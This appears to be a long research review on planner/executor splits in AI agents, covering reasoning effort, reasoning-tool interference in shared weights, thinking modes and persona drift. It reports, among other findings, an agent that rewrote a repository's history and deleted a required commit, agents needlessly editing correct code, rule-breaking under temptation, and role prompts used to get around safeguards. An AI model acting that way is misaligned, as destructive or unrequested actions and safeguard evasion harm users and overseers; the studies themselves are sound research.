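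The overthinking agents in the 2025 study neglected their environment, whereas these agents use their extra calls to return to it repeatedly, largely to check their own work. In a sample of coding tasks, all eight models checked more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. More checking did not always mean better execution. GLM-5.2, asked to clean up a code repository, passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit that the task required it to keep.

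Sun and colleagues started at the lowest effort level and retried at the highest only when the first attempt failed a correctness check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort. The comparison favors their method because it allows a second attempt and uses a reliable outside check to decide when to make one. Models that had to choose their own effort level from the task description did no better overall than random allocation. This looks like poor calibration, since the same model could often solve the task at a lower level than it chose.

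Reasoning effort affects obedience to instructions less consistently. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two GPT-5.6 models office tasks with a target they could reach only by using a forbidden tool. Low effort used about 43% fewer output tokens than maximum effort. Neither model used the forbidden tool at either effort level in 840 runs, so the experiment can't show whether effort matters when a rule is harder to follow.

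Studies in which agents broke rules differ on whether deliberation helps. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on a file-handling task, and reasoning before each command lowered the rate of violations at every size. The agents that acted directly inspected files more often than the reasoning agents did, but made worse use of the information. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents that faced a temptation had about 10% higher odds of failing when they had to deliberate first. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of compliance with US employment law, found that a little thinking moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in opposite directions under two kinds of workplace pressure, though one of those changes was not statistically significant. More reasoning effort does not make agents consistently less obedient, as it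 should if deliberating generally impaired execution.

### Acting before the task is clear

The engineer's bug report might be out of date. If a colleague has already fixed the confirmations, the agent should change nothing. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues built 200 tasks of this kind for *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) by applying the correct repair before the agent started. Agents running on five recent models still edited the working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

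Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra-high increased the share of cases in which it correctly left the code alone only from 61.5% to 65.8%, well within the margin of error. Asking it to reproduce the bug first lowered that share from 60.5% to 47.5%, but asking it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or abstain raised the share to 88.5%.

The same prompt had a drawback when the code still needed work. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested it on 150 tasks in which a weaker model had left a faulty repair.

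| Agent | Prompt | Edited code that was already right | Edited code that was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reproduce, then fix or abstain | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Reproduce, then fix or abstain | 11.5% | 6.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the needless edits to a bias towards action, which the prompt does reduce. But both agents edited wrong code no more often than right code. The two sets of tasks differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the agents seem to have been barely able to tell a finished repair from a faulty one. The prompt made them more reluctant to edit anything. An agent that considers both cases equally likely to need an edit needs a more revealing test, because a better threshold for editing can't separate them.

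Sometimes only the user has the missing information. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote task instructions from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software, to state what would count as success. They ran each version three times. With the clarified instructions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.1%, and its share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. Kimi 2.5 gained less on that second measure, rising from 35.7% to 38.2%.

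They also tested clarification after a failure. A simulated user explained how the agent's work differed from what the task required, and the agent could retry up to five times. GPT-5 reached 73.0% with these explanations and 64.5% when told only that it had failed, so the explanations helped beyond the extra attempts.

These gains are probably near the upper limit of what asking first could achieve, because the researchers wrote the clarifications using the scripts that grade the tasks, and few real users could state what they want so exactly. The experiment also does not show whether the agents would have known to ask. It does show how much worse an agent can perform when it acts on an unclear request, but a separate planner given the same request would lack the same information.

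### Interference or poor calibration?

None of these studies includes plan-only and act-only conditions, so none measures interference directly. The remedies offer indirect evidence. If an agent only misjudges when to stop thinking, correcting that judgement should restore the lost performance even though the same agent still plans and acts.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) begins by testing whether a model can follow a stopping rule. One of several boxes holds a prize, and each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by a factor γ below 1. The best policy is to choose a box as soon as its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to look in the most likely box. When given the probabilities, the small model Qwen3-8B could follow this policy.

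Real tasks don't come with probabilities, and models estimate them badly. On a set of factual questions, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Rescaling the stated confidence against past answers cut the gap to 3 points. When Ding and colleagues put corrected estimates in the prompt, agents made better decisions about when to look something up or run a test. The agents could already weigh the benefits of checking against the drawbacks but lacked accurate probabilities, which favours the calibration explanation.

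A search experiment is harder to explain this way. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Most kept searching until they ran out of steps. When the program around Claude Haiku 4.5 forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 of 284 questions correctly, whereas it answered only one of them when it wasn't forced to.

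Here the agent judged accurately but did not act on its judgement. Better estimates might not help such an agent, and writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. This could be interference, but nobody tested whether the agents would stop properly if stopping were their only job. In the effective remedy, the program counted useless results and, after five in a row, allowed the agent only to answer. This did not require a second agent.

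Training can also teach a single agent when to think. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs and removed a piece of reasoning wherever the model remained about as likely to take the same later actions without it. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to skip reasoning at such points. Compared with ordinary training, this cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four benchmarks. Success rose on one benchmark and fell slightly on the other three, never changing by more than 1.4 percentage points. The surplus reasoning seems to have wasted tokens without making the actions worse, since removing it should otherwise have raised success.

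The best candidates for real interference are cases where the content of the reasoning, not its length, makes the action worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that formed a strong guess while thinking and then searched for evidence to confirm it. Without thinking, the same agent sent a neutral query and found the answer. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. To measure the effect, researchers could fix the amount of thinking and the number of checks, then compare an agent that carries out its own plan with one that receives the same plan without the reasoning behind it. If the first agent still did worse, stopping at the wrong time could not be the cause.

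## Competition between reasoning and tool use in shared weights

The experiments so far take a model's weights as given. The agent that repairs the booking fault uses the same weights to reason about time zones and to write search commands, and training may have improved one of these skills at the expense of the other. If so, a planner and an executor running on the same model would both have the weakened skill, and separate prompts or contexts couldn't repair it.

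### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in four of 16 attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so training raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other 12.

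Each adjustment to the weights follows a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which a small change raises the expected reward fastest. Every token the model wrote contributes to the gradient, so researchers can compute the part that comes from any set of tokens.

Training all the weights takes a lot of memory and computation. A low-rank adapter takes less because it freezes a layer's original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then turns an input h into Wh + BAh. If a layer has 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, W contains 4 million weights, but an adapter of rank 8 contains only 32,000. A program can also switch adapters from one token to the next.

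### Measuring the interaction

In *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions with a Wikipedia search engine. The models could search up to four times and earned a reward only if their final answer exactly matched the reference.

They first labelled each token the model wrote as tool use if it was inside a search command, and as reasoning otherwise, including in the final answer. This division differs slightly from the one between deliberating and acting, because the decision to search counts as reasoning and only the wording of the query counts as tool use.

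They then trained three variants of the same model on the same data, using a mask to select which tokens contributed to the gradient. One variant learned only from reasoning tokens, another only from tool-use tokens, and a unified variant from both. The fourth model was the base model, without this training. They also combined these models into two hybrids without further training. In one, the base model wrote the reasoning and the tool-trained variant wrote the searches. In the other, the reasoning-trained variant wrote the reasoning and the base model wrote the searches.

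For each question, Li and colleagues sampled 50 answers from every variant and converted the success rate s into log-odds, z = ln(s / (1 − s)). They treated each variant's log-odds as a sum of effects. Write b for the base model's ability, r for reasoning and t for tool use, and br, bt and rt for what each pair adds or removes when training combines them. Then

- z(base) = b
- z(reasoning only) = b + r + br
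- z(tool only) = b + t + bt
- z(unified) = b + r + t + br + bt + rt

Subtracting the two middle lines from the last and adding back the first leaves

rt = z(unified) − z(reasoning only) − z(tool only) + z(base).

The hybrids drop out of this formula and serve only to separate r from br and t from bt. A positive rt means reasoning and tool use help each other, and a negative rt means they yield less together than the sum of their separate gains.

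The result was negative for most questions across several question sets, both for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The effects br and bt were mostly positive.

### What a negative interaction means

Suppose the four variants answer a question with these invented success rates:

| Variant | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.20 | −1.39 |
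| Reasoning only | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Tool only | 0.40 | −0.41 |
| Unified | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The interaction is 0 + 0.20 + 0.41 − 1.39, or about −0.78, even though the unified model is the best of the four. It is negative because the two separate gains, added in log-odds, predict a success rate of 0.69, and the unified model reached only 0.50. A negative interaction therefore shows that the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, which is a much weaker finding than that the unified model reasons and searches badly.

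The partial variants' gains can fail to add up even if reasoning and tool use don't conflict. The mask controls which tokens the model learns from, but training any variant changes weights that produce both reasoning and tool-use tokens. Both partial variants might therefore learn the same skill, such as keeping to the required format, and the unified model can't gain from it twice.

Very easy questions can also make the interaction negative when there is no interference. If the base model succeeds half the time and the other three variants all succeed 98% of the time, the interaction is −3.89. To bring it to zero, the unified model would need a success rate of 99.96%, which 50 answers can't reliably distinguish from 98%. Li and colleagues found the negative values concentrated on questions that each partial variant could already answer well, and interpreted this as interference between two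 well-learned skills, but a ceiling on the score would produce the same pattern.

### Do orthogonal gradients cause harm?

To explain the negative interactions, Li and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each question and compared the gradients computed from the reasoning tokens with those from the tool-use tokens. Gradients of the same kind from different attempts pointed in similar directions, but the reasoning and tool-use gradients were nearly at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues concluded that joint training follows a compromise direction that suits neither skill.

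The angles do show that the two kinds of token call for different changes to the weights, but the conclusion about harm doesn't follow. Let g_r be the reasoning gradient and g_a the tool-use gradient, and let training take a small step η(g_r + g_a). The improvement that the reasoning gradient predicts is

η g_r · (g_r + g_a) = η(|g_r|² + g_r · g_a).

When the gradients are orthogonal, g_r · g_a is zero, and reasoning improves by η|g_r|², as much as if the step had followed g_r alone. A small step can harm reasoning only if the product is negative, which means the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

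Each skill may still improve more slowly. If training limits the total length of each step and the gradients are equally long, a joint step improves each skill 71% as much as a step devoted to it would. Dividing the same length into two separate steps, one for each skill, would yield only 50%.

The proposed remedy, separate weights for reasoning and tool use, also makes the two gradients exactly orthogonal, because each is zero wherever the other is nonzero. Orthogonality in itself therefore can't be the problem. If sharing weights does cause harm, the cause must be something the angles between gradients don't capture. For instance, changes that are harmless in one small step may interact over many steps, or the optimiser may rescale the gradients so that the actual updates are no longer orthogonal. Evidence of harm has to come from what happens when the weights are separated.

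### Separate adapters in one model

Li and colleagues' remedy, Disentangled Action-Reasoning Tuning (DART), freezes the original model and adds one adapter for reasoning and one for tool use. When the model writes the marker that opens a search command, the program switches to the tool-use adapter, and it switches back when the command ends. Both adapters share one prompt and one context, so DART is still a single agent.

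The main comparison was with Search-R1, which trains all the weights jointly. Another was with MixLoRA, which has several adapters but blends them for each token, so reasoning and tool use still share trainable weights. The table shows the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference. Each average covers seven question sets, except the last model's, which covers four.

| Model | Joint training | MixLoRA | DART | DART's lead over joint training |
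|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.362 | 0.399 | 0.063 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.405 | 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.420 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.402 | 0.416 | 0.066 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.464 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.497 | 0.017 |

DART was ahead on every model. A single shared adapter of rank 16, the same total rank as DART's two adapters of rank 8, performed about as well as joint training, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the adapters' size. DART also came close to the performance of two fully separate models, one for reasoning and one for tool use, which the paper treats as an upper bound. These two controls are the best evidence that sharing trainable weights hurts performance.

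Weight sharing probably wasn't the only reason joint training did poorly on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, though. MixLoRA recovered 0.052 of the 0.066 difference in the table while still mixing reasoning and tool-use gradients.

In another test, Li and colleagues came closer to measuring a loss in one role by giving the jointly trained model and DART the same retrieved passages, taken from the joint model's own searches. DART still answered more questions correctly on both datasets they tried, so its advantage can't come only from better searches. DART's own searches also returned a passage containing the answer more often. Li and colleagues say they held the reasoning fixed in this second comparison, which would mean that joint training also weakened the searching itself, but they don't explain how they did this.

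The paper also tests one DART adapter at a time, with the frozen base model doing the rest. On one set of questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.372 with only the tool-use adapter, against 0.248 for the hybrid that took its searches from the variant trained only on tool-use tokens. The paper counts this as further evidence that joint training degrades each skill. But the hybrid's tool-use component had never learned from reasoning tokens, so interference can't have degraded it. More likely, the DART adapter did better because it learned to search while a reasoning adapter was improving alongside it. If so, reasoning and tool use benefit from training together, as long as they don't have to change the same weights.

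It is uncertain how far the result extends. DART's lead was smallest on the largest model, at 0.017. That model was tested on only four sets of questions, but this doesn't explain the small lead, since the lead on Qwen2.5-3B-Base was 0.090 on the same four sets. The largest model also belongs to a newer family, so its size may not be the reason. In a second task, writing database queries, DART averaged 73.1% and joint training 71.6%. The two-model system also scored 73.1%, so it was not strictly an upper bound.

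The tasks were also short. An agent that repairs software may run hundreds of commands, and much more of the work is in those commands than in a search query. Longer tasks could make interference worse, or give the model more training in using the two skills together. If shared weights are causing the booking fault, the remedy is further training, which doesn't require a second agent.

### Training only the planner

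A developer can go further and use a different model for each role. *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that operates scientific software by looking at screenshots and clicking. The planner, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, writes the next objective and names the button or menu to use. The executor, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5, turns this into an exact command, such as a click at a particular point. The two models have separate weights, but their contexts largely overlap because both see the same history and screenshots. The executor also sees the new plan.

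Sun, Cao and colleagues thought the executor was already competent and the planner was the bottleneck, so they froze the executor's weights and trained only the planner. At each training step, the planner wrote several candidate plans and the executor turned each one into an action. A plan earned more reward the more closely its action matched the one in a successful run, both in type (such as a click or typed text) and in details such as position. Training therefore couldn't damage the executor's weights, though a plan could still lose reward because the executor made a mistake.

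Each of four programs had its own trained planner, and all four planners shared one executor. On average over eight attempts per task, the planners and executor together solved 14.4% of the tasks. The planners' original model solved 7.6% alone, and the executor's original model solved 5.1% alone. GPT-4o paired with a larger UI-TARS model, using prompting without this training, solved 6.4% in single attempts.

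The gain is large, but it combines the effects of using two models and of extra training. The comparison doesn't include the same pair before training or a single model with equivalent training, so we can't tell from it how much the separation contributed. Sun, Cao and colleagues then trained one new planner on 770 successful runs by the four specialists, and it solved 21.0%. Reinforcement learning on all four programs at once had worked poorly. So a single set of weights could plan for all four programs better than four separate sets did, once the training was done in a suitable order.

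### Thinking and answering directly in one model

A related question is whether one model can learn both to reason at length and to answer immediately. Many developers train a single set of weights for a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, selected by a flag in the prompt. These modes differ from reasoning and tool use, since a model can call tools in either one. But they make similarly conflicting demands on the shared weights, which must produce long deliberation in one mode and suppress it in the other.

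Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, tracked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B through this process. They first trained it to reason, then added the non-thinking mode, and finally used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task. The figures are for the thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning training | After adding the non-thinking mode | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
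| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Scores on the hardest maths and coding tests fell by two or three points, while the tool-use score rose by 22. Yang and colleagues suspected that the broader training had weakened the model's specialised ability, and accepted the trade-off. The AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so the fall in maths amounts to less than one problem. No control model received the same amount of further training on reasoning alone, so the table can't show whether the non-thinking mode caused the losses.

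In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 80,000 maths examples each. One copy was trained only on examples with long reasoning, one only on direct answers, and the hybrid on a 5:4 mixture of the two. The hybrid had little more than half as many reasoning examples as the reasoning-only model, but in thinking mode it scored 86.1% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, against 86.7% for the reasoning-only model. On the 30 AIME problems, the hybrid scored 29.3% and the reasoning-only model scored 33.3%.

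The non-thinking mode changed much more. On MATH500 the hybrid scored 77.4% without thinking, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on direct answers. But its answers averaged 2,971 tokens instead of 430 and were full of words such as "wait" and "hmm". The hybrid was still reasoning in the mode that was supposed to leave reasoning out. Whether this is a benefit of sharing weights or a form of interference depends on whether the developer wants accuracy or quick answers.

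Wang and colleagues suggested, but didn't directly test, that the reasoning examples produce stronger gradients, which dominate training and keep the model from learning to be concise. They found that teaching the model to reason first, and adding direct answers afterwards, made the direct answers shorter without lowering accuracy. Their full recipe, which also used more direct-answer examples and different questions for each mode, cut the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585. Much of the leakage therefore came from how they had trained the shared weights.

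In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, later gave each mode its own copy of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and kept the attention layers shared. Compared with ordinary training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this cut the length of non-thinking answers on AIME problems from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens and raised their accuracy from 35.3% to 44.7%. Accuracy in the thinking mode hardly changed. In another test, the partly divided model matched or beat two specialists that each learned only one mode. DART had also done as well as two separate models.

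Combining two specialists after training works less well. In the same study, averaging the specialists' weights made accuracy collapse on two of the three tests. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder problem after merging a reasoning model with an instruction-following model. The merged model sometimes confused the modes or failed to close its reasoning block, but further training greatly reduced these errors.

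Training in one mode can also improve the other. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared two training methods on Qwen3-4B with the same compute. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave an average score of 62.0 in thinking mode, and starting with a period of training without thinking raised it to 65.7. If the modes only competed for weights, training the non-thinking mode should have lowered the thinking score.

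In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) examined how thinking and non-thinking modes overlap inside a model. They averaged the internal activations in each mode and took the difference as the direction from non-thinking to thinking. Training three models only in non-thinking mode moved their activations along this direction and improved their answers to competition maths problems. When Liu and Honavar reversed that movement, the models lost 42% to 79% of the improvement. They also reproduced most of the improvement in the original models, without any training, by pushing the activations along the same direction.

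Much of the apparent progress in answering directly therefore came from thinking behaviour the model already had. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reached the same conclusion and found that training in one mode alone can shift the boundary between the two modes. Sharing weights seems to weaken a developer's control over when the model deliberates more than it weakens the model's ability to deliberate. The engineer with the booking fault could find that the agent keeps reasoning after it has been set to act promptly.

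### What developers have done since

In July 2025, Qwen stopped combining reasoning and non-reasoning modes in one model. The April version of its largest Qwen3 model could switch between them, but the July version could only answer without reasoning (Willison, 2025, *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*). At the end of the month, Qwen released a smaller model as a separate pair, one for each mode. The Qwen team said it would train the two kinds separately "so we can get the best quality possible" (quoted by the AI hosting company Nebius, 2025).

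This decision, often cited as evidence that the modes interfere, shows that a developer with access to its own test results thought separation was worthwhile. But the announcement doesn't isolate the effect of separating the modes, because the new models also had three more months of development, and Qwen's documentation lists better handling of long contexts among their improvements.

Other developers have not separated the modes. Liu and Honavar, writing in September 2026, list recent models from Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Kimi that still use one set of weights for both. Qwen seems to have recombined them, since Laddha and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B both with and without reasoning in their 2026 tests of conflicting instructions. Quality may not be the only consideration, since one of Qwen's stated reasons for first combining the modes was that a single model is cheaper and simpler to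 deploy than two.

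## How an assigned role fades over a long session

A planner and an executor that run on the same weights differ only in the text they receive. The planner's system prompt usually opens with a sentence such as "You are a careful planner", and the executor's opens with a different one. If that sentence has little effect, or stops having one after an hour, the developer in effect has one agent rather than two.

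### What a role sentence changes

A language model gives each possible next token a probability that depends on all the text before it. A role sentence is part of that text, so it changes which continuations are likely. This is called role-conditioning. It adds no facts about the task and doesn't change the weights, so it can only affect how the model uses what it has already learned.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured how an assigned role affects responses to real requests. They collected conversations in which users had assigned a role, then wrote two versions of each request that differed only in whether they named the role. Both versions included the same checkable rules, such as using no commas or ending with a fixed phrase. One user wanted a framework for detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries.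 The model described a generic prediction pipeline when no role was named, but when "as a data scientist" was added, it also warned that giving fluids aggressively could endanger patients with brain injuries.

A judge model scored the replies against checklists that did not mention the role. For seven of the eight models, naming the role raised the score for expert depth by 1 to 20 percentage points and the score for procedural completeness by 4 to 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6's depth score did not rise, and its completeness score fell by 5 points. The overall gains remained after correcting for reply length, and they stayed positive when judges from three other model families rescored a sample. The role changed more than tone, since expert depth here includes setting priorities and noticing trade-offs and edge cases, which is much of a planner's work.

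But all eight models broke the explicit rules more often, with accuracy falling by 17 to 30 points. A program checked the rules, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. An executor has to follow exact instructions, so the sentence that deepens an agent's planning might make its execution less precise. These were short chats without tools, though, so the loss may not carry over to commands.

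Roles help less on questions with one right answer. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 sets of questions in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Even for Llama-3.1-70B, which did especially well with roles, the best kind of expert significantly improved results on only 37% of the sets. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered some models' scores by almost 30 points. That figure comes from the worst of several names or colours, so chance inflates it, but a role prompt can evidently have large effects unrelated to expertise.

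*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that short descriptions of an expert role lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%, and long ones lowered it to 66.3%. On open-ended tasks that a judge scored out of ten, long descriptions raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the coding score by the same amount. Hu and colleagues argue that a role strengthens what instruction training taught, such as format and tone, but disrupts the recall of facts and the strict logic learned earlier. Reasoning scores rose by 0.40, however, which doesn't fit that division. In models trained on another model's reasoning, almost any role improved reasoning and coding, whether or not it matched the task, so those gains probably came from the extra text.

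Telling the agent "You are a careful planner" may therefore lead it to list more ways a repair could go wrong, but probably won't help it find the fault in the date code.

### Why a role might fade

Persona drift is the gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from its assigned role. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At every round, they replaced one message with a test question and used a program to score whether the reply still followed the prompt. Compliance fell significantly within eight rounds, and the chatbots began to follow each other's instructions. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still cite the paper's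 explanation for the drift.

That explanation concerns attention. When a model generates token t, each of its attention heads distributes weights α_(t,i) over the tokens so far, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = Σ α_(t,i),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the system prompt. If a head spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of 200 tokens would receive 10% of it in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000.

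In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, so length alone can't explain the decline. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that falling attention and drift occur together. They also devised a way to boost attention to the system prompt, which kept models to their instructions with less loss of general performance than two alternatives. This gives some support to the idea that falling attention causes drift, but extra attention might strengthen an instruction no matter what had weakened it.

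Another proposed cause is the model's tendency to return to its default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and added test questions after each cut.

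The models stayed in character less as the dialogue went on, and they slipped faster when it consisted of ordinary tasks. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a role. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished role-playing replies from ordinary ones had fallen by 41%. Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered in character when asked about hurting someone, but refused after 102 rounds. Larger models drifted less but did not stop drifting.

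All the dialogues fitted in the models' context windows, and the difference between interviews and tasks remained after a correction for length, so the content of the conversation matters as well as its length. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that models playing a character generally followed instructions less well than the same models without one. The gap on general instructions narrowed in the interviews as the character faded. This resembles interference between the role and the task, although playing a vampire is a much stranger demand than planning a repair.

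The other speaker can also influence a model's replies. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates between models assigned opposite sides. When both speakers were copies of one model, their replies ended up with wording and content characteristic of that model, and the pattern was much the same with neutral roles. When the speakers were different models, each model's replies moved towards the wording and content characteristic of the other. GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily, while Claude Haiku was resistant. Ko and Geiping measured similarity between texts, so a model could move a long way in their analysis without abandoning its side of the debate.

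### Finding the default assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant in the activations of three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five prompts, which gave 1,200 replies per role. After discarding replies that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations over each role's replies. They then subtracted the mean of the vectors for fully played roles from the average activation of the model acting normally:

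v = (average for the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors).

The projection of a reply's activations onto v measures how close the model is to its default. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations along v, away from the assistant end, the models more readily took on other identities. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, invented a birthplace in São Paulo.

They next had other models simulate users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns and no system prompt for the model under test. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's normal range. They moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had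 moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on the latest message, which doesn't fit the idea that the role steadily fades, although that message itself depends on the earlier conversation.

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping. It sets a minimum τ for the projection and changes the activations h at several layers by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

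If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the rule adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around a model's safeguards, without lowering scores on ability tests. But it keeps a model close to its default, so it would weaken any assigned role far from that default.

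### Real coding sessions

A repair like the booking fault can take far more than 15 turns. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns, from users of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. To test a model without disturbing a session, they copied the context at a chosen point, asked the model one unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy. Their main test uses five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an assistant, which disclaims personal preferences. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the average score after the real session.

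Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, and 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. Claude Opus 4.1 had almost no gap, which Ding and colleagues call an important open question, but it scored only 0.88 after filler. It already talked freely about its preferences, so its score had little room to fall. In later tests of newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

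The size of these gaps depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 with the main judge but 0.037 with five judges combined, and some of the five gave a negative gap. The ranking of the models varied less between judges. Most of the models in the main comparison were reading a transcript that Claude had written, so they may have been copying Claude's manner. How they would drift in their own sessions remains untested.

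The drift also began early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated real session produced about the same gap as the session's own text.

Compacting the history did not reset the drift. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. This may be because almost any real working text can shift a model's manner within a few steps, in which case a summary of the work, followed by more work, would shift it too. Ding and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

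A single reminder of about 78 tokens worked much better. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a one-line command. In a test with Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, and the score was still near the maximum about 100 messages later. Reminders in the same format with unrelated content, such as unit conversions, reached 1.90 to 2.16, so part of the benefit came from any orderly interruption. Giving the plain instruction before the session and again before the question produced a slightly higher average of 2.99. But telling a model that it has no aesthetic preferences practically gives it the answer to a question about beautiful code. The higher score therefore shows that the model still follows a recent instruction, but not that it has recovered the whole role.

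### Why the coding results differ

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, and Ding and colleagues found a lot in some models. Their studies differ in more than length:

| | Lu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Position of activations along one direction | Judge's score for an assistant-like manner |
| Sessions | Simulated, up to 15 turns | Real, 28 to 2,484 user turns |
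| What the model was answering | The next coding request | A personal question unrelated to the work |
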